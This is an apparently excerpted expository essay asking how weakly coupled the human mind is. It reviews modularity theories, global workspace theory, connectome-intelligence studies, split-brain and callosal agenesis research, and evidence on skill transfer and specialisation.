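The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote the most detailed defence of massive modularity, and his *Moderately Massive Modularity* describes a mind that is largely but not wholly modular. One of his arguments resembles the story of Hora and Tempus: evolution builds complex systems gradually, so it needs parts that can change separately. Critics reply that many biological traits can't change separately. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. Carruthers also argues that a mind can't search everything it knows in a reasonable time, so each part must have access to only some of the mind's information. The philosopher Richard Samuels points out that a part may have access to all of that information without searching all of it.

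Defenders of modularity had to loosen its definition to extend it to central thought. For Carruthers, a module can draw on some outside information, but not all of it. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban drop encapsulation as a requirement and define modules by their specialised functions. A mind could be massively modular in their sense even if its parts exchanged information freely, so evidence for this version does little to show whether the mind is weakly coupled.

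### How does an input reach the right module?

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor replied that a wholly modular mind could not even direct information to the right place. Clarke reconstructs the argument in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*. Suppose a mind has only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for squares, and each switches on when an input carries the right label. If one mechanism attaches both labels, it has to handle both shapes, so it is less specialised than the modules it serves. If each shape has its own labelling mechanism, something has to send the right inputs to each mechanism, and the same problem arises.

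The senses might be able to sort squares from triangles, but they can't sort every kind of input. Cosmides and Tooby propose a module for detecting cheats, based partly on a task in which people have to find violations of a rule "if P, then Q". People often fail when the rule is abstract but do well when breaking it means taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Before the module can detect a cheat, something has to recognise that a deal is taking place. Nothing in the light reaching the eye identifies a scene as a deal, and Fodor doubted that an encapsulated mechanism could reliably recognise one.

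Barrett proposed a solution in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005). An enzyme in a cell floats among many kinds of molecules and binds only to those that fit, so nothing has to deliver the right molecule to it. Similarly, perceptual systems could put their outputs into a common pool, and each specialised system could pick out the ones that match its own template, without a central router. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) accepts that the model avoids the infinite regress but argues that the way it does so has serious drawbacks.

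The pool seems to answer the objection that a wholly modular mind is impossible in principle. Templates that recognise a deal or a threat would still be hard to build, but *On the input problem for massive modularity* argues that every theory of the mind faces this difficulty. Fodor's own central system would also have to recognise a deal somehow.

The pool doesn't show how a mind judges which explanation is simplest overall, because a module that responds to one matching item at a time can't assess the whole set of beliefs. Clarke accepts that people make such judgments, within limits, and concludes that some part of the mind must be non-modular. He adds that Cosmides and Tooby never ruled this out. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much of the mind is general-purpose and what that part does.

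### Specialists and generalists in the cortex

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for both kinds of part. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people and found that 12 of them had a region on the underside of the brain that was more active when they looked at faces than when they looked at common objects. Some later results suggest that the region is less specific to faces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also active when people perceive cars and birds.

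Brain damage provides a stronger test, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after such damage, a condition called prosopagnosia, while their cognition is otherwise normal. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What Is Special about Face Recognition?*, studied a man with the opposite problem, who recognised faces normally but had great difficulty recognising objects and reading words. If faces were simply harder to recognise than objects, damage could impair face recognition alone but should not impair object recognition alone. Together, the two patterns suggest that face and object recognition depend on partly separate machinery.

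Language has its own regions too, mostly on the left side of the brain. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, located these regions in each participant separately and found that most of them responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working memory tasks or music. Damage to these regions can cause aphasia, a loss of language, without a general loss of reasoning. The three men in *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) had severe difficulty with grammar, but they could still calculate and solve problems with brackets, which are nested much like sentences.

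Other regions respond to almost anything difficult. The neuroscientist John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network. They lie mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and towards the upper back of the brain. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, compared hard and easy versions of several tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring distracting information. The same small patches of cortex became more active in the harder versions, even when they analysed each brain separately. Averaging different people's brains can make neighbouring regions look like one, which may explain some reports that a single area serves many functions. For example, Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, contains a patch for language right next to one that belongs to the multiple-demand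 network.

Damage to the two systems also has different effects. *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) compared maps of both systems with the brain injuries of 80 patients. Patients with more damage in the multiple-demand system had lost more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage in the language system didn't predict this loss but did predict difficulty in producing words quickly.

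These findings fit neither side of the older debate very well. Fodor expected central thought to have no distinctive location in the brain, because it would need access to everything. Massive modularity implies that the mind has many specialized systems, but a general-purpose system is important for the unfamiliar problems that Cosmides and Tooby found hardest to explain. In *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain*, Duncan (2010) suggests that this system breaks a complex task into steps and holds what each step requires. Such a network doesn't have to contain all of a person's knowledge, but it must communicate with the regions that store it.

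### Does language join the modules?

Carruthers and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke have proposed that language connects the specialised systems. A sentence such as "the keys are left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour, and the same grammar can combine almost any two subjects. If language can express the results of different modules, it could join results that would otherwise remain separate.

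Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) tested this in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*. Participants stood in a small rectangular room with one blue wall and watched the experimenters hide an object in a corner. They then closed their eyes and turned around until they were disoriented. The shape of the room rules out only two of the four corners. If the object is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner has the same layout, and participants need the blue wall to tell the two apart.

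Adults normally went to the correct corner. In earlier experiments, rats and young children had often searched the two matching corners about equally, as if they had not noticed any colour or marking. Adults did the same when they had to repeat a recorded passage aloud as they listened to it. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect, so the researchers argued that the problem was not simply distraction. Participants who were repeating speech could still remember colours and shapes separately, and failed only when they needed to combine them.

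Later experiments weakened this interpretation. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, obtained the original result when participants didn't know in advance what the task would be, but not when they received explicit instructions. A spatial task without words interfered at least as much as repeating speech. In a larger room, neither task stopped participants from using the coloured wall. Evidence from fish also counts against the idea that only language can join the two kinds of information. Sovrano, Bisazza and Vallortigara (2002), in *Modularity and spatial reorientation in a simple mind*, found that fish trained in a rectangular tank with one blue wall learned to use colour and shape together.

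Language may still make combining information easier. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned a new sign language at different stages of its development (*Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, 2010). Those who learned it later, when it was more complex, described locations more consistently and were better at finding hidden objects after being disoriented. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with language being one useful way to combine information, though not the only one.

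### The global workspace

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory, in which the connection between the mind's parts doesn't depend on words. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version based on neurons. Like Barrett's pool, the workspace makes information available to many specialised systems, but it holds only one main item at a time. This limit may be part of the reason people struggle to do two demanding things at once.

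When a smoke alarm goes off while someone is reading, specialised systems in the brain process the page, the feel of the chair and the sound of the alarm, mostly without the person being aware of it. These signals compete. Stronger signals have an advantage, and attention can further amplify those that matter to the person's goals. When the alarm's signal passes a threshold, neurons with long-distance connections in the frontal and parietal lobes begin to reinforce it, and it reinforces them in turn. Dehaene calls this sudden, self-sustaining change ignition. It suppresses the competing signals, so the reader loses track of the sentence.

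The long-distance neurons then broadcast the winning content across the brain. Memory can supply the fact that there is bread in the toaster, the language system can produce a warning, and the systems that plan movement can prepare a walk to the kitchen. None of these systems needs a direct connection to the part that recognised the alarm. The activity soon fades or another signal replaces it, and the neurons can then broadcast new content.

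Evidence for the theory comes from comparing stimuli that people notice with similar ones that they don't. In *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) showed people words for 29 milliseconds. When other shapes appeared just before and after the words, people couldn't see them, but the words still produced activity in visual regions involved in reading. Without those shapes, people could see the words, and activity spread to parietal and frontal regions, as broadcasting predicts. However, people who see a word can also think about it and report it, which may account for some of the additional activity.

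*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) describes a test planned jointly by supporters of the two rival theories. Integrated information theory links consciousness to the way a network's parts form a causal whole. The researchers used three methods, including electrodes inside the skull, to record brain activity in 256 people as they viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, because the workspace would have to update each time.

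The results gave partial support to broadcasting. The researchers could tell from activity in frontal regions what category of image a person was seeing, and activity in frontal and early visual areas became synchronised in ways that depended on the image. But they generally didn't find the second burst, though this could be because participants had little reason to notice an image disappearing. And the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some details, such as which way a face was turned. That is harder to reconcile with a broadcast of everything in the experience, but it would fit a broadcast of mainly a summary. The rival theory also failed one of its main tests, because the lasting synchronisation it predicted within the back of the cortex did not appear. The experiment concerned conscious perception, so it did not directly test whether broadcasting helps people solve problems.

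### How weakly coupled is the human mind?

The wiring of the cortex also indicates how strongly its areas are coupled. For *Weight Consistency Specifies Regularities of Macaque Cortical Networks*, Markov, Misery and colleagues (2011) injected a tracer into areas of monkeys' brains and counted the neurons that sent connections there. About 80% were in the injected area, 15% were in neighbouring areas and only 3% were in more distant parts of the cortex. In a later study of 29 areas, the same group found about two thirds of the possible links between them. Most pairs of areas are therefore connected, but far fewer neurons form long-distance links than connections within an area.

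This looks much like Simon's building, with most of the interaction inside the rooms. But the comparison is limited because neuron counts don't measure influence or bandwidth, and human brains may differ from those of monkeys. A connection that carries little information can also have a large effect, as the fire alarm did. If the workspace theory is roughly right, a small amount of information can redirect most of the brain within a second.

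The human mind therefore seems to be weakly coupled in how much information its parts exchange, but less so in how much they influence each other. Beliefs don't easily influence perception, much of reasoning can survive the loss of language, and the mind can share widely only a small part of the information it holds at any moment. This is enough to reject the claim that narrow channels between specialised parts must keep a system below human intelligence. It doesn't support a design made only of specialists, because people also have the multiple-demand network, and those who lose more of it become worse at solving unfamiliar problems.

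## Does more integration make a human brain more intelligent?

Human brains differ in how strongly their parts are connected. If weak connections between the parts limit intelligence, people with more integrated brains should score higher on intelligence tests, and people who lack a major connection should score lower. Researchers have tested the first prediction by scanning thousands of mostly healthy people, and the second by studying small groups of patients.

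### How a scan becomes a network

Researchers map the brain's wiring with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it, so a program can trace the likely course of each bundle. The traced paths are called streamlines, and the number between two regions is a rough estimate of how much wiring joins them. In *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) used this method to map the links between 85 brain regions. They kept only the 818 of 3,570 possible links that appeared consistently in three separate groups of people.

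Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. The person usually lies awake in the scanner for several minutes without a task, and researchers draw a link between two regions if their activity rises and falls together. Hilger and colleagues scanned people for five minutes and kept the strongest 10% to 30% of the correlations in each brain, so that everyone's network had the same number of links. A link doesn't prove that one region influences the other, because a third region may drive both.

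Researchers then summarise the whole network in a few numbers. Global efficiency is the average of 1/d over all pairs of regions, where d is the smallest number of links between the two. It is high when most regions are only a few links apart. A region's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. A small-world network has both high clustering and short paths.

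For example, 1,000 people might stand in a circle, each able to talk only to the nearest five people on either side. A message to the opposite side takes 100 steps. With a few telephone lines between random places, most messages would need far fewer steps, although nearly all conversation would still be local. A small-world network can therefore be weakly coupled, since its short paths depend on a few long links.

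### Are weak, long-range links the key?

Neuroscientist Aron Barbey's network neuroscience theory attributes g to the brain's ability to move between different patterns of activity. In this theory, strong connections give quick access to familiar knowledge, while weak ones help people form the new combinations that unfamiliar problems require. *Network neuroscience theory best predictor of intelligence* (University of Illinois, 2022), which describes an earlier test of the theory on 297 students, defines weak connections as those with relatively few fibres.

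The largest test by Barbey's group is *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 831 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans and test scores. They combined the two kinds of scan, using patterns of activity to estimate how much each physical connection could transmit. They then tried to predict each person's g from the resulting network.

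Models that used connections across the whole brain predicted general intelligence better than models limited to a single network, such as the one linking frontal and parietal regions. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, reports that the weak connections that predicted higher scores tended to be long and the strong ones short. People with higher scores also had more strongly small-world networks. The researchers checked their findings in a separate sample of 145 people.

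If these results hold, more intelligent brains would have dense local clusters joined by sparse long-distance links, which is a form of weak coupling. The results would not suggest that connecting every region to every other region makes a brain more intelligent.

A larger study found no such pattern. Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025), in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, analysed resting brain scans of 5,937 children and repeated the analysis on 847 adults. Neither global efficiency nor small-worldness had a meaningful relationship with general cognitive ability. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reports that the children were nine or ten years old and that even a model combining all nine whole-brain measures the team tested could barely predict general cognitive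 ability.

Measures of single regions did much better, and 15 of 16 were significantly related to the children's scores. The best predictor was within-module degree, which measures how well a region is connected to the rest of its own module. Higher within-module degree went with higher scores in some regions, including the cerebellum, and with lower scores in others, including the striatum, deep in the brain. Together, these regional measures captured 36% to 39% of the predictive power of a model that used all of the more than 87,000 connections.

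Molloy's 847 adults, like Wilcox's sample, came from the Human Connectome Project, so different populations can't easily explain the conflict. But the studies analyzed different networks. Wilcox and colleagues combined wiring with activity, while Molloy and colleagues used activity alone, so "small-world" describes a different object in each study. The physical wiring may be related to g in a way that resting activity doesn't reveal.

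Other large samples support the null result, at least for resting activity. In *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*, Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) analysed four data sets with more than 2,000 people in total. Neither global efficiency nor small-world organisation was significantly associated with g in any of them, and clustering was significantly associated with g in only two.

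An early study of 19 people helped popularize the idea that intelligent people have more efficient brain networks. With so few participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can report only a large effect or none. A later study of 1,096 people, which could have detected a correlation of about 0.06, found no relationship between efficiency and a composite score of cognitive ability.

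The regional results are also less settled than Molloy's study suggests. Metzen and colleagues looked for individual regions whose efficiency or clustering predicted g, and found none that did so consistently across the four data sets. But they didn't test within-module degree, Molloy's best predictor, and their samples were smaller. Their statistical method selects only some regions, and when many regions carry similar information, it may select different ones in each sample.

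### Modules and control

Modularity (Q) is a more direct measure of how separate the parts of a network are. In the 309 adults whom Hilger and colleagues scanned, the correlation between Q and IQ was 0.03. The data were about three times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. The study could still have missed a weak relationship, since with a sample of this size the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.08 and 0.14.

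The connections of some individual regions did vary with IQ. In people with higher IQs, the right anterior insula, a region that helps to detect important events, had more links to other modules and fewer within its own. A region in the middle of the frontal lobe and two where the temporal and parietal lobes meet showed the opposite pattern. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average over the whole brain. A more intelligent brain might therefore be more integrated in some places and more divided in others, but have the same overall Q as a less intelligent one.

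One study of children, *White matter microarchitecture and structural network integrity correlate with children intelligence quotient*, did find that those with higher IQs had less modular wiring and denser networks, with more of the possible links present. Extra links between modules reduce Q, so these two findings may be the same result measured in two ways. Hilger and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone's network the same density.

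Network neuroscience theory also predicts that modal controllability, a region's ability to push the brain into states that take a lot of energy to reach, should support fluid intelligence. Average controllability, the ability to move the brain into easily reached states, should support crystallised intelligence, the use of accumulated knowledge. Wilcox and colleagues found that people with higher g had more regions with high modal controllability.

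In *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026) tested whether the two kinds of control correspond to the two kinds of intelligence. For 945 adults from the same Human Connectome Project, they measured physical wiring and activity patterns that change during a scan. Both kinds of control predicted fluid and crystallised intelligence about equally well, and predicted g better than they predicted either of these.

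A simpler measure, the total strength of a region's connections, predicted the scores about as well. This is unsurprising because one can calculate both kinds of controllability, exactly or approximately, from the squares of those connection strengths. Regions with weak connections automatically score high on modal control, so the finding that more intelligent people have more such regions may be weak evidence about control itself. Ng and colleagues also found no general support for the idea that weaker connections are better. Where a region's total strength helped predict g, greater strength usually went with higher scores.

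### Scanning people during an intelligence test

Most of these studies scanned people at rest, but coupling should matter most when someone is solving a problem. In *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing*, Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2025) scanned 67 people while they worked on Raven's matrices, a test that involves finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. The researchers divided the cortex into 200 regions and subtracted each person's resting values to isolate the effect of the test.

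The number of links a brain region had (its degree) was not significantly related to test scores in any region after correction for the number of regions tested. In four regions, a wider spread of links across modules (a higher participation coefficient) was related to higher scores, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48. Two of these regions were in the frontal lobes, and two were near the border of the parietal and temporal lobes.

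These places overlap with the general-purpose multiple-demand network, and damage to that network predicts a loss of fluid intelligence. They also include the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, where Hilger and colleagues had found *fewer* links between modules in people with higher IQs. Both results could be true if, in intelligent people, this area stays relatively separate at rest and connects more with other modules when a problem requires it. Nobody has yet tested this in a large group.

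The correlations are probably too high. With 67 people and 200 regions, only strong correlations reach statistical significance, and those that do tend to be inflated by chance. A second group of 131 people took the same test while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Those with higher scores had more complex signals at slower timescales, which Thiele and colleagues associate with long-distance communication in the brain. This is consistent with the scans, but signal complexity is an indirect measure of how regions communicate.

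### More connections or a bigger brain?

The study by Buchanan and colleagues is far larger, with 38,824 people aged 26 to 84. Nearly all came from UK Biobank, a long-term health study, and the researchers set aside half of that group to check their predictions. People with more wiring tended to have higher g. For whole-brain measures based on the number of streamlines, the standardised associations (roughly comparable to correlations) ranged from 0.12 to 0.28.

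The associations were spread across much of the brain. Between 40% and 53% of the 818 links were related to g, depending on how the researchers measured them. Significant links within a hemisphere outnumbered those between hemispheres by more than four to one, mostly because the network itself contained almost four times as many links within hemispheres (647) as between them (166). The ratio is therefore weak evidence that communication between the hemispheres matters less.

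The number of streamlines also correlated strongly with brain size (0.80), because a program finds more paths in a larger brain. People with larger brains also tend to have somewhat higher g, with a correlation of about 0.3. If brain size were the only reason that streamlines and g were related, their expected correlation would be 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24, about the size of the associations that Buchanan and colleagues found. We therefore can't tell from a raw streamline count whether a brain is better connected or just larger.

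To separate the two, the researchers repeated their regional analysis with streamline density, which adjusts the number of streamlines for the volume of the regions they join. Local efficiency measures how well a region's immediate neighbours are connected to each other. Its average association with g fell from 0.10 to 0.03, and the association became slightly negative in some regions.

The data are compatible with two explanations for this drop. The original association may have been mostly a side effect of brain size, or a larger brain may help people think partly because it contains more wiring. In the second case, correcting for volume removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Buchanan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but acknowledge that brain size inflated the associations.

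Fractional anisotropy and mean diffusivity don't have this problem, because neither is more than weakly correlated with brain volume. Fractional anisotropy is higher when fibres are well organised, and mean diffusivity is lower when tissue is more intact. Both were related to g in the expected direction, with typical whole-brain associations of 0.13 for fractional anisotropy and −0.08 for mean diffusivity. These associations tended to become stronger with age in UK Biobank, which may mean that they partly reflect how well a person's brain has aged. They are better evidence that g is related to the condition of the brain's connections than that it is related to their number.

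It is also hard to tell which feature of the wiring matters. In this study, g was associated with efficiency, a sign of integration, but also with clustering, a sign of specialised local groups. In networks built from physical wiring, both measures correlate almost perfectly with average connection strength. A correlation between g and small-world organisation could therefore reflect stronger connections overall.

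### What can small correlations show?

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the differences between people. If one picked two people at random and guessed that the person with the higher network score was more intelligent, the guess would be right about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.03, it would be right 51% of the time. When Buchanan and colleagues combined all 818 links to predict g in the people they had set aside, their best correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the differences.

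These correlations don't establish causation, though their small size doesn't rule it out. Education and health could affect both wiring and test scores, and years of demanding mental work may change the wiring. The studies also aren't five independent tests, because Wilcox, Molloy, Metzen and Ng all studied people from the Human Connectome Project, and one of Metzen's other data sets came from the same source as Hilger's.

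The most serious limitation applies equally to positive and null results. All the people in Hilger's study had modular brains, and their Q values differed little, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Comparing people who differ so little can't show how a large change in coupling would affect intelligence. That would require studying people whose brains fall well outside the normal range.

### Cutting the link between the hemispheres

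The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, is the main connection between the left and right halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. After the operation, patients can usually walk, talk and look after themselves much as before, and doctors who examined such patients in the 1940s found few lasting effects.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen tested patients with a severed corpus callosum by sending information to only one hemisphere. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and a word such as "key" appears to the left of it for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move. Anything to the left of the dot reaches the right hemisphere first. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, so the patient says they saw nothing. Yet their left hand, which the right hemisphere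 controls, can often find a key by touch among objects hidden behind the screen.

This severe loss of integration has surprisingly little effect on ordinary tests of intelligence. *Cerebral specialization and interhemispheric communication* (Gazzaniga, 2000) describes patients whose verbal IQ and ability to solve problems remained intact, although the hemisphere that speaks had lost direct contact with half of the cortex. One reason may be that the patient can look freely at the test page, so the left hemisphere sees the whole problem and can solve it alone. Similarly, the members of the shelter committee would have had no trouble if each had received all eleven facts.

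Cutting the connections between the hemispheres does impair some abilities. *Memory impairment after commissurotomy in man* (Zaidel and Sperry, 1974) found that patients did poorly on standard memory tests, though their epilepsy could also have damaged their memory. *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) found that two patients could report the presence and location of an object anywhere in their field of view, but could not compare two objects on opposite sides of it. Enough information crossed between the hemispheres by other routes to locate an object, but apparently not enough to compare it with another.

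Separating the hemispheres even helped with one task. In *Independent hemispheric attentional systems mediate visual search in split-brain patients*, Luck, Hillyard and colleagues (1989) asked split-brain patients and people with an intact callosum to find a target among similar objects. The patients searched about twice as fast when the objects were spread across both sides of the screen instead of crowded into one, as if each hemisphere were searching its own half. People with an intact callosum gained no advantage. Like the lookup task for teams of transformers, this search divides into parts that need almost no communication.

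### How much of the callosum is enough?

In December 2025, Bekir and colleagues reported on four patients who had undergone this kind of surgery. Three had a completely severed corpus callosum and showed the expected disconnection. The fourth still had about 1 cm of it at the back and showed no disconnection. A small part of the brain's largest connection was enough for the two halves to work together on these tests.

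An older case suggests that the location of the remaining fibres matters. *Cognitive interaction after staged callosal section* (Sidtis, Volpe and colleagues, 1981) describes a man, J.W., whose surgeons cut the back half of his callosum first and the front half some weeks later. Between the operations, he couldn't name a word shown only to his right hemisphere, but he could often describe things associated with it. For "knight", he described fighters on horseback in old-fashioned helmets before he arrived at the word. He lost this ability after the second operation.

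The front of J.W.'s callosum seems to have passed on roughly what the word meant, while the visual detail needed the back. After his first operation he still had about half of his callosum, yet he couldn't name the word directly. Bekir's patient had much less left, but in a part that serves vision, and had no such difficulty. Different researchers tested the two patients decades apart, and J.W.'s brain had had only weeks to adapt. Even so, the difference is hard to explain if only the number of surviving fibres matters.

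The usual bedside tests can't show that 1 cm of callosum does everything the whole structure does. They ask a patient to name an object in the left hand, or to copy with one hand the position of the other. Choosing among ten familiar objects requires just over three bits. A channel could carry that much and still be too narrow or too slow for comparing two complicated pictures. The tests also don't measure how well a patient learns something new over several weeks, or reasons about a problem when the relevant facts start out in different hemispheres.

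Patients can also pass information between the hemispheres outside the brain. If a red light is shown only to the right hemisphere, the left may guess "green". The right hemisphere can then trigger a frown or a shake of the head, which the left hemisphere feels, and the patient corrects the answer. These movements carry very little information, but enough for a choice between two colours, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that information crossed inside the brain.

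### People born without a corpus callosum

*Agenesis of the corpus callosum* (Paul, Brown and colleagues, 2007) reports that at least one person in 4,000 is born without all or part of the corpus callosum. Many also have other brain abnormalities, and some have severe disabilities. Others have IQs in the normal range, though often lower than one would expect from their families.

These people usually pass the tests that split-brain patients fail, such as naming an object shown only to the right hemisphere. A brain that develops without a callosum may send more information through the smaller connections that remain. In *Intact bilateral resting-state networks in the absence of the corpus callosum*, Tyszka, Kennedy and colleagues (2011) found that eight adults with this condition had networks of activity across both hemispheres much like those of eight other adults. A resting scan can therefore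 look almost normal even when the main physical connection is missing, which is another reason not to treat such scans as a measure of bandwidth.

People with agenesis of the corpus callosum can have a normal IQ and still have cognitive deficits. To isolate the effect of the callosum, studies often include only people with an IQ of at least about 80 (the population average is 100). In *The neuropsychological syndrome of agenesis of the corpus callosum*, Brown and Paul (2019) identify three main problems in this group: slower transfer of information between the hemispheres, generally slower thinking, and difficulty with complex reasoning and unfamiliar problems. They often manage routine tasks well but fall behind when tasks are more complicated or allow less time. Many also have trouble understanding jokes, figures of speech and other people's intentions.

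Some of the reasoning problems may come from slow processing. Marco, Harrell and colleagues (2012), in *Processing speed delays contribute to executive function deficits in individuals with agenesis of the corpus callosum*, found that differences in processing speed helped explain poor performance on tests of planning and mental flexibility. One would expect this if information still passes between the hemispheres but takes a longer or narrower route. Performance would then suffer most on problems that require many exchanges in a limited time.

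The missing callosum may not be the only cause, since the genes or events that prevented it from forming could also have affected other parts of the brain. Selecting people by IQ also excludes the people the condition harmed most. But those who remain still have trouble solving unfamiliar problems, which is central to general intelligence. Their difficulties are better evidence that weak coupling impairs thinking than the small correlations found in healthy brains.

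Where connections are seems to matter more than how many there are, at least within the range found in human brains. Whole-brain measures of integration predict intelligence weakly or not at all after controlling for brain size, while the best results for single regions link higher intelligence to more integration in some regions and less in others. A centimetre of callosum in the right place can do things that half the callosum in the wrong place can't. The total amount still matters when it is too low, and people born without a callosum have trouble when a problem is new, complicated and urgent.

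## Why can one person not be good at everything?

Even people with healthy, well-connected brains become expert in only a few things. A heart surgeon usually can't also design bridges or play the cello professionally. The surgeon and the bridge designer differ mainly in what they have learned. Almost everyone has the same kinds of specialised brain regions, such as those for faces and language, so having these regions doesn't explain why people become expert in different things.

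People also specialise when they don't have to. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still spend the day operating, because an hour of surgery is worth much more than an hour of typing. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it would lead people to divide up work even if everyone could learn every job. People's choices of work are therefore a poor guide to their limits. Their attempts to learn more, or to do more at once, are better evidence.

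### How far do skills carry over?

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each chess position, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. When the positions came from real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed around 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master had no advantage.

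The master's general memory was therefore nothing special. Chase and Simon suggested that he recognised familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as one item. A master may know about 50,000 such patterns, which would take 10,000 hours to learn at one every 12 minutes. The study tested only three players, and later studies found that masters have a slight advantage on random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. But that advantage is tiny compared with their advantage on real positions.

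This result fits Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's 1901 proposal that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. By this account, studying analytic geometry should help a student learn calculus more than studying Latin grammar, which should not help. Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks near transfer and improvement on very different ones far transfer.

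*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with a meta-analysis of meta-analyses covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. The training programmes included working memory exercises, video games, and lessons in music or chess. After working memory training, people improved on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations more than the control groups did, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 62% of untrained people. On tasks unlike the training, such as tests of reasoning or language, the advantage across all the programmes was 0.12 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 55%.

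Even these figures are probably too high. The typical study had about 20 people in each group, too few to reliably detect any but very large effects, and small studies are more likely to be published if they report success. People may also try harder on the second test if they think the training worked. Sala and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of missing studies and looked separately at studies whose control groups also did something demanding. With both corrections, near transfer fell to 0.19 and far transfer to 0.00.

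The result of exactly zero deserves some suspicion because, when the corrections for missing studies gave no clear sign of an effect, the researchers used whichever estimate was closest to zero. This rule favours the conclusion that training does nothing, but it made little difference, since the comparison with active control groups had already reduced far transfer to 0.04 before any correction.

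These programmes usually lasted weeks or months. Schooling lasts for years, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year raises IQ by roughly one to five points. General ability can therefore improve, but slowly. A person who wants to be good at ten unrelated things still has to learn most of each one separately.

Even a completely integrated mind would transfer knowledge poorly between unrelated fields, so poor transfer does not show that the mind keeps its knowledge in sealed compartments. A chess master's knowledge of arrangements of pieces has almost no bearing on calculus, so full access to it would not help with an equation. If integration failed, a person would have useful knowledge and not use it.

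Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak demonstrated such a failure in the early 1980s. They asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumour without destroying the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Other students first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About 30% of them solved the problem, and the figure rose to about 75% when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many students had the knowledge they needed but, like the members of the shelter committee, didn't look for it.

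### Is there too much to know?

Even a fast learner has to choose what to study, and the amount of knowledge keeps growing. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that as a result, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can study for longer, or they can specialize and work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

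Jones looked for these trends in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Among inventors who worked alone, the chance of switching technical fields from one patent to the next fell by about 6% per decade.

He also found that inventors start at almost the same age in every field. In 31 of 36 technical categories, the average age at first patent was about 29. Team sizes differed much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. In fields with more background knowledge, people apparently learn a smaller part of the field and rely more on colleagues, rather than studying for much longer.

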